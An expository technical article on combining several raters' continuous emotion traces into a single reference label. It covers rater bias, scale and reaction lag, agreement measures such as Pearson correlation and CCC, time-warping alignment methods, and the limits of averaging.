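# Combining several people's continuous ratings into one reference signal: rater bias, reaction lag and differences of scale

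## The problem of turning several traces into one signal

Continuous rating measures how a quality of a recording, such as the emotional intensity of a conversation or the violence of a film, changes from moment to moment when no instrument can measure it directly. A rater watches or listens and moves a slider, joystick or mouse wheel as the quality seems to rise and fall, while software stores the position, often many times a second. The stored series is the rater's trace, and the quality being judged is the construct. Because people judge differently, researchers usually collect several traces of each recording and combine them into one, a step called fusion. They then use the result, the reference label, as the measure of the construct in a study or in training a model.

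In *Annotation and Processing of Continuous Emotional Attributes*, Metallinou and Narayanan had raters move a mouse along a horizontal line to show how activated an actor seemed in videos of fifty theatrical improvisations. (Activation, which most other work calls arousal, is the intensity of an emotional experience; valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is.) Three raters' traces of one performance rose and fell at much the same moments, with a mean correlation of 0.67, but at different heights on the scale. The raters were careful. They had trained on the software, had watched about a fifth of the recordings in advance, and could redo a trace until they were satisfied with it.

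Disagreement of this size is common. In *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026), the mean correlation between raters of the same sequence ranged from 0.38 for novelty to 0.57 for goal conduciveness (how far events further a person's aims).

The demand for a single signal comes mostly from machine learning. A program that learns to recognise emotion in speech needs a target value for each moment, and Atcheson, Sethu and Epps (2018), in *Demonstrating and Modelling Systematic Time-varying Annotator Disagreement in Continuous Emotion Annotation*, report that typical systems take the mean over raters as the truth. Clinical research has a similar need. *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) draws on ratings of therapy sessions, in which raters turned a mouse wheel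 to record first valence and then arousal. But some research questions require the separate traces. *Decreased intersubject synchrony in dynamic valence ratings of sad movie contents* used average joystick ratings to choose film clips but mainly examined how closely viewers' ratings moved together, which a single signal would have hidden.

Rating tools have changed in ways that matter for fusion. FeelTrace (2000) had raters judge two dimensions at once. Later tools mostly ask for one, because rating two together is more demanding and one dimension can crowd out the other (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2019, *PAGAN*). GTrace uses a scale with fixed ends, while RankTrace uses an unbounded scale and keeps the whole history of the trace in view. The PAGAN tool is a website that offers versions of GTrace and RankTrace, so researchers can recruit raters online.

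### A simple model of one trace

Most methods of fusion start, openly or not, from something like this description of what rater a does:

yₐ(t) = gₐ · z(t − τₐ) + bₐ + eₐ(t)

Here yₐ(t) is the rater's trace at time t and z is the construct, which nobody observes. The scale gₐ is how far the rater moves the slider for a given change in z. The reaction lag τₐ is the time between an event and the rater's response to it. The bias bₐ is a constant offset that makes all of the rater's ratings somewhat high or low, and eₐ(t) is the remaining error. Suppose that arousal jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 ten seconds into a clip. A rater who notices the jump, but has a scale of 0.5, a lag of three seconds and a bias of 0.1, will produce a trace that steps from 0.2 to 0.4 at second thirteen, which is three seconds late and half the size of the actual change.

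The model also implies that any method using the traces alone can recover the construct z only up to a scale, an offset and a shift in time. Doubling z and halving every gₐ leaves the traces unchanged. So does adding a constant to z and adjusting each bₐ to match, or moving z earlier and lengthening every lag by the same amount. If five raters all respond three seconds late, their traces will look perfectly aligned with one another, and only a comparison with the recording can reveal the delay.

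In *Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings*, Mundnich, Booth and colleagues (2019) list several ways real raters departed from the model when rating a colour whose true intensity was recorded: varying reaction times, drifting biases, overshoot after fast changes, differing interpretations of the scale, and difficulty holding a rating steady when the colour didn't change.

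Adaptation level theory, which Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021) invoke in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, offers a plausible psychological explanation for drift. It holds that people judge a stimulus by its distance from a running average of earlier ones. If so, a rating of 0.5 in the second minute may not mean the same as a rating of 0.5 in the ninth. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) cites evidence that lag depends on the rater's age and concentration and on the behaviour on screen, so a single τₐ per person is an approximation.

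Booth and Narayanan (2024), in *People make mistakes*, describe raters who overshoot the value they intend when marking a rise or fall, and raters who move the slider while the stimulus is constant, perhaps to correct an earlier misplacement. These errors are harder to correct because many raters make them in the same places and in the same direction, so averaging does not remove them.

Even assuming a straight-line relation between construct and rating may be too strict. Booth and Narayanan (2020) concluded in *Fifty shades of green*, a study with a known signal, that monotonic functions can describe raters' distortions. Under such a function, the rating never falls as the construct increases, but equal steps in the construct may produce unequal steps in the trace.

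### From raw traces to a reference label

The usual procedure has four steps: cleaning, alignment, rater selection and fusion. A recent example is *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026), a speech collection built from 77 hours of podcasts. At least six raters used a joystick to rate each three- to seven-minute part on a scale from −100 to 100.

Cleaning resamples the traces at the same regular times. The joystick software sampled at irregular intervals, about 33 times a second on average, so Martinez-Lucas and colleagues took medians over short windows to get ten values a second. Where a window was empty, they repeated the previous value. For crowd-sourced ratings of film violence, Booth and Narayanan interpolated to one value a second and marked gaps in the data as missing, which avoids assuming that an absent rater's rating stayed the same.

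Many researchers also smooth the traces, and the choice of filter affects the result. In *MuSe-Toolbox*, Stappen, Schumann and colleagues (2021) show a trace that a 4.25-second moving average flattens visibly more than a Savitzky–Golay filter of the same width, which fits a low-degree polynomial within each window. Some researchers also subtract each trace's mean, a step that Ringeval (2016) mentions for RECOLA, a widely used set of video calls in French. This removes the model's bₐ term. Subtracting the mean separately for each recording also removes any real difference in level between a calm call and a heated one.

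Alignment deals with lag, either through a fixed shift or through time warping, which stretches and compresses each trace until it lines up with a chosen reference. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues moved every label back by three seconds, a figure they took from earlier work. Booth and Narayanan warped their violence traces because crowd workers' attention and internet connections vary. They capped the distortion at five seconds and used one rater's trace as the reference. By the argument above, warping removes differences in lag between raters but leaves the lag they share.

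Some studies select which raters' traces to combine. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues checked agreement and plotted the traces, then removed two workers and collected replacements. Metallinou and Narayanan kept only raters whose traces had a correlation above 0.45 with at least one other rater's. Their fifty videos each showed two actors, which gave 100 cases to label. The rule left a usable label for activation in 80 cases, for valence in 84 and for dominance (how much control a person has) in 73. The violence study used clustering to split the ten raters of each clip into two groups and kept the group with the higher agreement. For one clip from the comedy *The Hustle*, that group had three people. The traces alone do not show whether the other seven were inattentive or saw the violence differently, and the procedure produces the same label in either case.

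Combining the traces is often the shortest step. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues averaged them. Others weight each rater by how closely they agree with the rest or, as in *SEWA DB* (2019), use canonical time warping to find a component that the traces share with one another and with features of the audio and video. Stappen and colleagues found that no method had become standard, and attributed this partly to code being so scattered that few people could compare the results.

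### Two readings of the same numbers

All these steps leave open what a value in a trace means. If the values are treated as interval data, their sizes and the differences between them are meaningful, so a move from 0.2 to 0.4 is as large as a move from 0.6 to 0.8, and one rater's 0.4 is comparable with another's. An ordinal reading keeps only the order of values or the direction of change. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) defines ordinal labels as having an order but no notion of distance.

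Whether raters appear to agree can depend on whether we compare the levels of their traces or the way the traces change. Wu, Barthet and colleagues (2025) describe two contrasting cases in *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations*. In the first, the traces lie far apart but rise and fall together, so the raters disagree about level but agree about change. In the second, the traces stay within a narrow band but move in different directions, so a measure of spread would suggest agreement where there is little.

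Melhart and colleagues tested both readings on real ratings. Thirty-six people rated arousal in three two-minute videos, and the team scored agreement between them (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) first on average values in three-second windows and then on average changes. For a shooter game, changes gave 0.20 and values 0.15 with the unbounded RankTrace scale, while changes gave 0.15 and values 0.19 with the bounded GTrace scale. This is weak evidence for the ordinal reading, because changes gave higher agreement in only three of the six combinations of tool and video, and no score passed 0.21. Melhart and colleagues favour relative processing in their summary, but their results support it only if the least popular video, where agreement was close to chance, is excluded.

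### Correlation and concordance

The two measures that recur most in this field differ over exactly these matters of level and range. Pearson correlation, r, is the covariance of two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, adds penalties. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂,

CCC = 2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

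*Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019) notes that the squared difference of means in CCC penalises an offset between the two series. Unequal standard deviations also lower CCC. When one series is plotted against the other, r is 1 if the points fall on any rising straight line, but CCC is 1 only if they fall on the 45-degree line where the two series are equal.

Take a trace A with five values, and three other traces that differ from it only in offset or scale:

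| Trace | Values | r with A | CCC with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A + 2 (offset) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2A − 3 (scale) | −1, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2A − 1 (both) | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 0.57 |

In the second row, both variances are 2 and the means are 3 and 5, so CCC is 4 / (2 + 2 + 4), or 0.5. None of the three changes affects the Pearson correlation.

Differences in reaction lag can also lower measured agreement. If one rater marks a brief event as 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and another marks it one step later, as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, Pearson correlation and CCC are both −0.25, although the raters disagree only about the timing. This is a good reason to align traces before selecting raters by agreement. Stappen and colleagues prefer CCC for weighting raters partly because Pearson correlation ignores phase shift and the order of samples, but CCC is calculated from the same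 means, variances and covariance, so it handles timing no better.

The right measure depends on whether level and range are meaningful in the comparison. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues used Pearson correlation to compare their labels with older ones for the same speech, which other raters had given on a scale from 1 to 7. The correlations were 0.46 for valence, 0.53 for arousal and 0.44 for dominance. They used CCC to train and score their models. To score well on CCC, a model must match the level and range of the reference label as well as its movements, including any part of them that came from the raters' habits or the fusion method.

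### Four views of what the traces contain

Researchers disagree about how much of a trace to trust, and they choose their methods accordingly. The oldest method is to take the mean or median, which *Learning Annotation Consensus for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes as traditional. It is based on the view that traces hold usable values whose errors largely cancel in a careful average. A second view is that each rater distorts the construct in a regular way, which a statistical model can estimate and undo. A third is that people are reliable about order and direction but not about values, so the reference label should come from comparisons. A fourth is that disagreement is information about the recording and fusion should preserve it. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), for example, keeps the raters' standard deviation alongside their mean for each three-second window.

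## Reaction lag: a constant shift or a changing delay

All four views need traces that are aligned in time. Suppose one rater marks a shout at second 12 and another marks the same shout at second 16. The mean of their traces has two bumps, each half as high as either rater intended, and the standard deviation is large at both moments although the raters agree about the shout. Comparing directions of change doesn't help, because the first trace may already be falling when the second starts to rise. Even *Beyond the Mean*, which aims to preserve disagreement, aligns the traces first.

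Researchers have treated the lag as one constant for all raters, a separate constant for each rater, or a delay that changes from moment to moment. The more flexible approaches are closer to how people respond, but they can also erase real differences between raters.

### How late raters are

Mariooryad and Busso (2013) measured reaction lag most directly in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*. They used SEMAINE, a collection of conversations in which an operator plays a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character to draw emotional reactions from a user. They picked five moments of clear expression and found by hand when each of six raters' traces changed in response. The mean lag was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds for valence, and most lags fell between one and six seconds. In five of the sixty cases, the rater did not respond.

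Lag varied more between events for the same rater than between raters for the same event. The standard deviation across events averaged 1.73 seconds for activation and 1.93 for valence, compared with 1.30 and 1.58 across raters. In the most extreme case, one rater registered a change in valence after 1.4 seconds and another registered it after 9.9. Subtracting a constant lag for each rater would leave much of the variation in place, because each rater's own lag changes between events.

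Mariooryad and Busso used only five events and chose them because they were clear. An ambiguous expression presumably takes longer to judge, and a slow drift in mood has no single moment from which to measure a lag. Still, other estimates are of the same order. *Enhancing Empathic Accuracy* (Nghiem, Kouros and colleagues, 2024) lists published ranges of 0.5 to 4 seconds, 3 to 6 seconds and 0.48 to 6.24 seconds, as well as the 2 to 11 seconds that Mariooryad and Busso estimated automatically.

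### Estimating a constant lag from the recording

The automatic method looks for the shift at which a trace fits the recording best:

1. Software describes the user's face in each video frame with 23 numbers, 20 for muscle movements such as raising a brow and three for the angle of the head. The muscle values are zero for a neutral face, so together the numbers stand in for the emotion, which nobody can observe.
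2. The trace moves back in time by τ seconds.
3. A formula gives the mutual information between the facial features and the shifted trace. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every τ from 0 to 15 seconds, at intervals of 0.04 seconds. The estimated lag is the smallest τ at which mutual information reaches a local maximum.

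Computing mutual information generally requires the full joint distribution of the two variables. Mariooryad and Busso assumed that this distribution is Gaussian, which gives a closed form:

I(X; Y) = ½ log [ det Σ_X · det Σ_Y / det Σ ]

Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices of the facial features and the trace, and Σ is their joint covariance matrix. For a single trace, the expression equals −½ log(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the trace's variance that a linear regression on the facial features explains. Under the Gaussian assumption, the method therefore finds the shift at which this regression best predicts the ratings, and it would miss a strongly curved relation.

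Mariooryad and Busso took the first local maximum to find the start of the plateau, because the curves rise and then flatten. But the whole curve is shallow, so small changes in procedure can move the estimate by seconds. Averaged over the training sets, mutual information for activation stays between roughly 0.145 and 0.160 bits at every shift from 0 to 15 seconds, which corresponds to an R² of about 18% to 20%. The estimated lag for activation averaged 4.57 seconds over nine training sets but was 5.44 seconds on all the data. In an earlier version of the method, described in *Analysis and Compensation of the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, Mariooryad and Busso sorted the ratings into classes instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution. For the same conversations, that version gave 2.27 seconds with two classes and 3.94 with four.

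The method also depends on facial expressions reflecting the quality being rated. The estimated lag was about one second for expectation (how predictable events seem to the person) and about ten seconds for power (another name for dominance). Mutual information was only about a third as high for these two qualities, and Mariooryad and Busso left them out of the later tests. The ten-second lag is probably due more to the weak link between faces and power ratings than to slow raters.

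Estimates for individual raters ranged from roughly 2 to 11 seconds. Of the six raters whom Mariooryad and Busso had measured by hand, the same person was the slowest by both methods. This rater's mean lags were 4.1 seconds for activation and 5.3 for valence when measured by hand, but 7.5 and 10.9 when estimated automatically. The automatic estimates seem better for ranking raters than for determining how many seconds of lag to remove.

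### How well fixed shifts did

Mariooryad and Busso tested the corrections on 1,049 turns of speech from nine users. They averaged the ratings over each turn and clustered the turns into two, three or four classes by activation, valence or both. They then trained a classifier to predict a turn's class from the face or the voice, always testing it on a user left out of the training data. Timing could matter a good deal because the median turn lasts 2.76 seconds, so a three-second lag can give a turn the rating meant for whatever came before it.

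The table averages the accuracies they report over the nine tasks for each kind of input:

| Correction to the traces | Accuracy from face (%) | Accuracy from speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 45.0 |
| Fixed shift of 1 second | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Fixed shift of 2 seconds | 51.8 | 46.5 |
| Fixed shift of 3 seconds | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| One estimated lag for all raters | 52.3 | 47.1 |
| One estimated lag per rater | 51.9 | 48.2 |
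| Raters aligned with each other, then one estimated lag | 52.0 | 47.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from shifting the traces, and the choice of shift matters less. For speech, a constant three-second shift did better than the estimated common lag, and Mariooryad and Busso report no significant differences between their estimated common lag and the other corrections. Shifting did not help in every task. When the classifier had to separate two levels of activation from the face, accuracy fell from 60.4% without a shift to 59.1% with a three-second shift.

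More seriously, each row of the table measures accuracy against a different set of correct answers. Shifting a trace changes the average rating of each turn, so Mariooryad and Busso recomputed the classes after every shift, and accuracy could rise because the new classes happen to be easier to tell apart. They limited the problem by starting each clustering from the unshifted class centres, and a score that gives every class equal weight also improved, but there is still no fixed target for comparing the rows. The significance tests are also too lenient because they treat 1,049 turns from nine people as independent. In addition, the lags for each rater were estimated using conversations that were later used for testing.

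The results for speech are the best reason to believe that the improvement is real. Lags estimated from faces alone made the labels easier to predict from voices, and so did the fixed shifts, which were not fitted to anything. This is good evidence that a lag of zero is wrong, but only weak evidence that any estimate beats the three-second shift that Martinez-Lucas and colleagues used.

### Dynamic time warping

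No single shift can correct the lag of a rater who responds to a laugh after one second and to a sarcastic remark after five. Dynamic time warping handles such cases by repeating samples of either series, so that some stretches move further than others. In *Canonical Time Warping for Alignment of Human Behavior*, Zhou and de la Torre describe the algorithm as pairing samples of two series x and y to minimise the sum of squared differences between paired values. The two first samples must be paired, as must the two last. Each step advances one or both series by a single sample, and neither can move backwards.

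The number of possible pairings grows exponentially with the length of the series, but a recursion finds the best one without listing them all. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i samples of x with the first j samples of y. Then

D(i, j) = (xᵢ − yⱼ)² + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

The algorithm fills in a table of these costs, then follows the route with the lowest total back from the last cell. In the earlier example, two raters' traces of one brief event had a correlation of −0.25 because the second rater responded one step later. Trace A (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) runs down the side of the table, and trace B (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) runs along the top.

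| A \ B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **0** |

The bold cells in the body of the table show one best route. It repeats the first sample of A and the last sample of B, so both traces are now 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The total difference between them is zero, and their correlation is now 1.

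Because the algorithm compares values, it can treat a difference in level as a delay. Suppose two raters respond to a steady rise at the same time, but one has a bias of +1, so their traces are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 3, 4. If the traces are left in step, the total difference between paired values is 4. Pairing the 1s, the 2s and the 3s reduces the total to 2, so the algorithm introduces a delay of one step that neither rater had.

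### Limiting how far a trace can move

A warp without limits can also align two people's reactions to different events. Nghiem and colleagues faced this problem in research on empathic accuracy, which compares a viewer's ratings of a speaker's emotions with the speaker's own. They note that the ratings may differ because the viewer understood the emotion but recorded it late, or because the viewer misread it. Alignment should correct the delay but not the misreading, which is what such a study measures.

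Nghiem and colleagues' method matches the slopes of the two series instead of their values, so a constant offset between the values doesn't affect the match. But in a 108-second recording, the unlimited version paired a viewer's peak at about 40 seconds with a small bump in the speaker's ratings at about 65 seconds, which would mean the viewer anticipated the change by 25 seconds. People do anticipate each other's emotions to some extent, so a viewer's response can come before the speaker's own rating, but they thought this bump was probably noise.

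To fix this, they cap how far any moment can move. If γ(t) is the time in the viewer's trace that the method pairs with time t in the speaker's, the rule is |γ(t) − t| ≤ ν for every t. In a table like the one above, this means ignoring every cell more than ν from the diagonal. Nghiem and colleagues used caps of six, eight and ten seconds, and Booth and Narayanan's five-second limit for film violence has the same effect.

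A real viewer's undelayed ratings are unknown, so Nghiem and colleagues simulated viewers and then distorted the timing of their ratings. The table shows the distance between the recovered and original ratings for 500 simulated viewers at each of three levels of accuracy. A smaller distance is better.

| Alignment method | Accurate viewers | Moderately accurate viewers | Inaccurate viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
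| Warping with an 8-second cap | 3.33 | 5.10 | 7.80 |
| None | 3.57 | 5.33 | 7.82 |
| Best fixed delay | 4.39 | 6.72 | 11.35 |
| Warping without a cap | 3.75 | 8.13 | 14.25 |

Capped warping did better than the other three methods at every level, but its advantage over doing nothing was small and almost disappeared for inaccurate viewers. Unlimited warping did the most harm where viewers and speakers really disagreed, because it distorted the viewers' ratings towards emotions they had not perceived. However, the simulation is unfair to fixed delays because its random distortions left the start and end of each recording in place, so, unlike real raters, no simulated viewer was late throughout.

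The cap also has to be close to the largest true distortion. In a further simulation with an eight-second cap, recovery was most accurate when that distortion was between about six and ten seconds. Published lags are only a rough guide for setting the cap, because estimates range from half a second to eleven seconds.

### Canonical time warping

Zhou and de la Torre designed canonical time warping for series that differ in scale, or even in what they measure, as a trace of arousal differs from a set of facial features. It minimises

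J = ‖ V_Xᵀ X W_Xᵀ − V_Yᵀ Y W_Yᵀ ‖²

Each column of X and Y is a moment in time, and each row is a feature. The matrices W_X and W_Y repeat samples, as in dynamic time warping, while V_X and V_Y combine the features into weighted sums. Constraints centre both series on zero and fix their variance. Without them, setting all the weights to zero would give a perfect score.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the weights held constant, dynamic time warping finds the best alignment. With the alignment held constant, canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of X and Y that correlate most strongly. Each round lowers J or leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm stops when the change is small, though the solution may be only locally best. For two single traces, the weights are two numbers, so the method amounts to warping the traces after standardising their level and range.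 This would remove the false delay in the example of the biased rater.

In tests on 100 synthetic pairs with known distortions, canonical time warping and a more flexible variant had lower errors than three competing methods. The algorithm also aligned two people's smiles more closely at the peaks that human coders marked. None of these tests involved continuous ratings. Zhou and De la Torre (2016), in *Generalized Canonical Time Warping*, later extended the method to sequences from several people, as in fusion. Stappen and colleagues offer a procedure that aligns the raters' traces and then weights them by agreement. *A Physiologically-Adapted Gold Standard for Arousal during Stress* (2021) describes this procedure with canonical time warping as the alignment step and applies it to two raters' traces together with physiological signals.

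A flexible correction of timing can have the same effect as a flexible correction of values. Zhou and de la Torre show this with two sine waves that are out of step. Shifting one in time makes them match, but so does rescaling it and adding an offset, if the scale and offset can change from moment to moment. The traces alone are not enough to tell which correction is right. A method that adjusts timing freely can therefore also compensate for a drifting bias, just as one that adjusts values freely can compensate for lag.

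### The lag that all raters share

Aligning traces with each other recovers only the differences between raters' lags. Adding raters does not help, because each new trace adds one independent difference but also one unknown lag, so n raters always have n unknown lags and only n − 1 independent differences.

Alignment can even make a label later. Mariooryad and Busso estimated lags for activation that average 4.1 seconds over their eight raters, with 7.5 seconds for the slowest. A plain mean of the traces would be about four seconds late, and blurred. If a researcher chose the slowest rater as the reference and warped the other seven to fit, agreement would rise and the label would be seven and a half seconds late. Mariooryad and Busso themselves picked a reference rater at random when they aligned raters with each other, but they then estimated the remaining common lag from the facial features.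 (They also allowed raters to differ by no more than one second, which is hard to square with their own estimates for individual raters.)

Estimating the common lag from the recording, whether from facial features, sound or an event whose time is known, requires an assumption. Facial features, for example, give the right lag only if the face changes when the construct does. If viewers sense danger in a scene before the actor looks afraid, they are reacting to something other than the actor's face, and the estimated lag will be too short.

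### Networks that learn the delay

A neural network that predicts ratings from speech can estimate the lag as part of its training. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost built such a network in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, using reference labels from RECOLA and from German conversations in SEWA. They first trained a separate small network for every shift from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4 seconds. Accuracy improved as the shift increased to 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence. For valence it then stayed level up to 3.2 seconds, which they took to mean that no single delay was correct.

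To avoid training a network for each candidate, they added a layer that delays its input by a learnable amount τ. It convolves the input with a shifted filter,

h(t) = 2f · sinc(2f(t − τ)), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu)

The filter passes only frequencies below f, which removes fast fluctuations that human ratings rarely contain. Its wave changes smoothly with τ, so training can adjust τ along with the network's other parameters. A pure delay would need an infinitely narrow spike, which gives the training algorithm no usable gradient.

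Khorram and colleagues trained a version with a single delay twenty times for each dataset and emotional dimension, starting the delay at a random value between 0 and 20 seconds. Most runs ended between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, in line with the exhaustive search. In RECOLA, 80% of the arousal runs ended in that range, but only 45% of the valence runs did. The others settled on a value that was only locally best, so a delay learned in one training run is not a reliable measurement.

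The full network makes several predictions at once, each with its own delay, and mixes them with weights that depend on the sound at that moment, so different kinds of sound can have different lags. The network needed at least eight delays for arousal and sixteen for valence to come close to its best accuracy. On SEWA, allowing delays longer than 7.5 seconds did not improve accuracy further. During laughter, accuracy dropped once the network could use delays longer than 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence, which suggests that raters recognise laughter faster than they judge other speech.

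The mean CCC for speakers not used to choose the settings was higher than with the same team's earlier network. In RECOLA it rose from 0.794 to 0.814 for arousal and from 0.419 to 0.475 for valence. In SEWA it rose from 0.374 to 0.433 for arousal, which was not a significant gain, and from 0.336 to 0.432 for valence. The gains may not all come from handling delay, because the earlier network had a different design and adding delays also gives a network more predictions to combine. On the SEWA test set, a recurrent network without explicit delays did slightly better, with 0.422 against 0.412 for arousal and 0.405 against 0.379 for valence. A network with enough memory can learn to respond as late as the raters did.

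Predicting late labels well does not correct them. The delays that Khorram and colleagues learned belong to labels already fused from six raters, so they do not describe any one person. Alisamir, Ringeval and Portet (2022), in *Dynamic Time-Alignment of Dimensional Annotations of Emotion Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, attempted to correct the traces themselves. One network rewrites each rater's trace, a weighted average combines the results into a reference label, and a second network predicts that label from the sound. The second network is linear and has no memory, so it cannot make up for a delay and the first network has to remove it. They trained both to minimise

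L = [1 − mean cross-CCC] + [1 − CCC]

The first term keeps each rewritten trace similar to the original, as measured by their CCC averaged over relative shifts from 0 to 10 seconds. The second rewards a label that can be predicted well from the sound.

For RECOLA, the correlation between the label and a basic audio feature rose from 0.221 to 0.484 for arousal and from 0.069 to 0.283 for valence. The CCC for prediction rose from 0.528 to 0.720 for arousal and from 0.289 to 0.538 for valence. These gains are much weaker evidence than they seem, because Alisamir and colleagues trained the first network to make the labels predictable from sound and then tested how well sound predicted them. As in the SEMAINE tests, the target changed along with the method. The network could also change a trace's values as well as its timing, so the gains do not show that it found the right delays. Since raters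 had watched video with the sound, the method may also have removed their responses to things they could only see.

Agreement between raters is a somewhat more independent check, because the loss does not directly reward it. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when raters' traces vary together, rose for arousal from 0.48 to 0.53 in RECOLA and from 0.35 to 0.43 in the Chinese part of SEWA. In the Hungarian part, where raters agreed least to begin with, it fell from 0.11 to 0.05 for arousal and from 0.21 to 0.14 for valence. Alisamir and colleagues concluded that this kind of alignment needs some minimum of agreement. If so, it is least reliable for recordings with low agreement, where researchers most need it.

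### Ratings of music start late

Listeners who rate music also need time at the beginning of each piece before their ratings become meaningful. Aljanaki, Yang and Soleymani (2017), in *Developing a benchmark for emotional analysis of music*, cite one study that found median orientation times of 8 seconds for valence and 12 for arousal, and another in which participants took 8.31 seconds on average to give a first judgment. In the ratings they collected for 58 full-length songs, agreement between raters began to settle only around the thirteenth second, although the raters had listened to the music beforehand.

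Shifting or warping a trace cannot repair its opening seconds, because the listener has not yet formed a judgment. Aljanaki and colleagues removed the first 15 seconds of ratings from their benchmark, a third of each 45-second excerpt. According to the research they cite, the delay also depends on the music's tempo, genre and familiarity, so a fixed cut will discard usable ratings of some songs and keep unusable ratings of others.

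## First view: errors cancel in a careful average

The simplest way to combine aligned traces is to take their mean at each moment. The case for doing so is that raters' mistakes are partly accidental. One person overrates a raised voice, another's attention wanders and a third lets the joystick slip, but they rarely make the same mistake in the same second. Because they are all responding to the same recording, averaging keeps what their responses share and largely cancels the accidental mistakes.

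The mean is also transparent, because anyone who has the traces can recompute it and it has no settings for a researcher to adjust until the label looks right. With n raters, an error by one of them moves the label by only 1/n of that error. The mean doesn't require estimates of each rater's lag, scale and bias, and a few minutes of ratings may be too little data to estimate them. In *Modeling Gold Standard Moment-to-Moment Ratings of Perception of Stress from Audio Recordings*, Nirjhar and Chaspari had four psychology students rate the stress in 339 recorded speeches. They call the mean straightforward, but object that it ignores differences between raters.

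### How far errors cancel

Suppose that at a given moment each of n raters makes an error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the error of the mean has variance σ²/n. With six raters, the typical error is about 41% of one rater's, and halving that requires twenty-four raters.

Now suppose that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², because it contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives

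Var(error of the mean) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Only the second term shrinks as raters join. The first is a floor, as the table shows for σ² = 1:

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

With ρ = 0.2, no number of raters is worth more than five independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the limit is two.

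Here ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, which we cannot determine from the traces alone. If the true signal has variance s² and is unrelated to the errors, the correlation between two traces is (s² + ρσ²) / (s² + σ²). A correlation of 0.6 could mean that s² is 0.6, σ² is 0.4 and the errors are independent, in which case averaging enough raters would recover the signal almost exactly. It could also mean that s² is 0.2, σ² is 0.8 and ρ is 0.5, in which case averaging even an unlimited number of raters would leave an error variance of 0.4, twice the variance of the signal.

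Some shared errors come from the equipment. Nirjhar and Chaspari started every trace at "no stress", where it stayed until the rater pressed a key. The joystick used for the MSP-Conversation labels springs back to neutral when a rater lets go. Either design can shift several traces in the same direction at once, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

### Three raters and one event

Suppose the true value steps from 0.2 to 0.8 at second 10. Rater A lags by one second, with a scale of 1 and no offset. Rater B lags by three seconds, with a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.3. Rater C lags by five seconds, with a scale of 1.2 and an offset of −0.1. None of them makes random errors.

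| Seconds | Truth | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 10–11 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 11–13 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| 13–15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 15–20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The mean rises in steps over four seconds, although all three raters marked the change as sudden. It passes its midpoint at second 13, which is late by the average of the three lags. A model trained on this label would learn a gradual rise that didn't happen and that no rater perceived.

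Shifting the mean back by three seconds puts its midpoint in the right place, but the mean still rises in steps, starting at second 8, two seconds before the event. Shifting each trace back by its own lag works better, because all three traces and their mean then step at second 10, with the mean rising from 0.25 to 0.79. This mean equals 0.9 times the truth plus 0.07, where 0.9 is the average scale and 0.07 the average offset. Averaging has not corrected anyone's scale or offset, but no correction was needed, because the average of linear functions of the truth is also a linear function of it.

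Standardising each aligned trace, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes the three identical. In a 20-second clip, each steps from −1 to +1. The label already had the right shape, so standardising changes each rater's influence. Before, C's rise of 0.72 counted for more than twice B's rise of 0.30, and afterwards they count equally. This helps if B uses less of the scale, but if B's hand is as unsteady as everyone else's, stretching B's trace also magnifies the unsteadiness.

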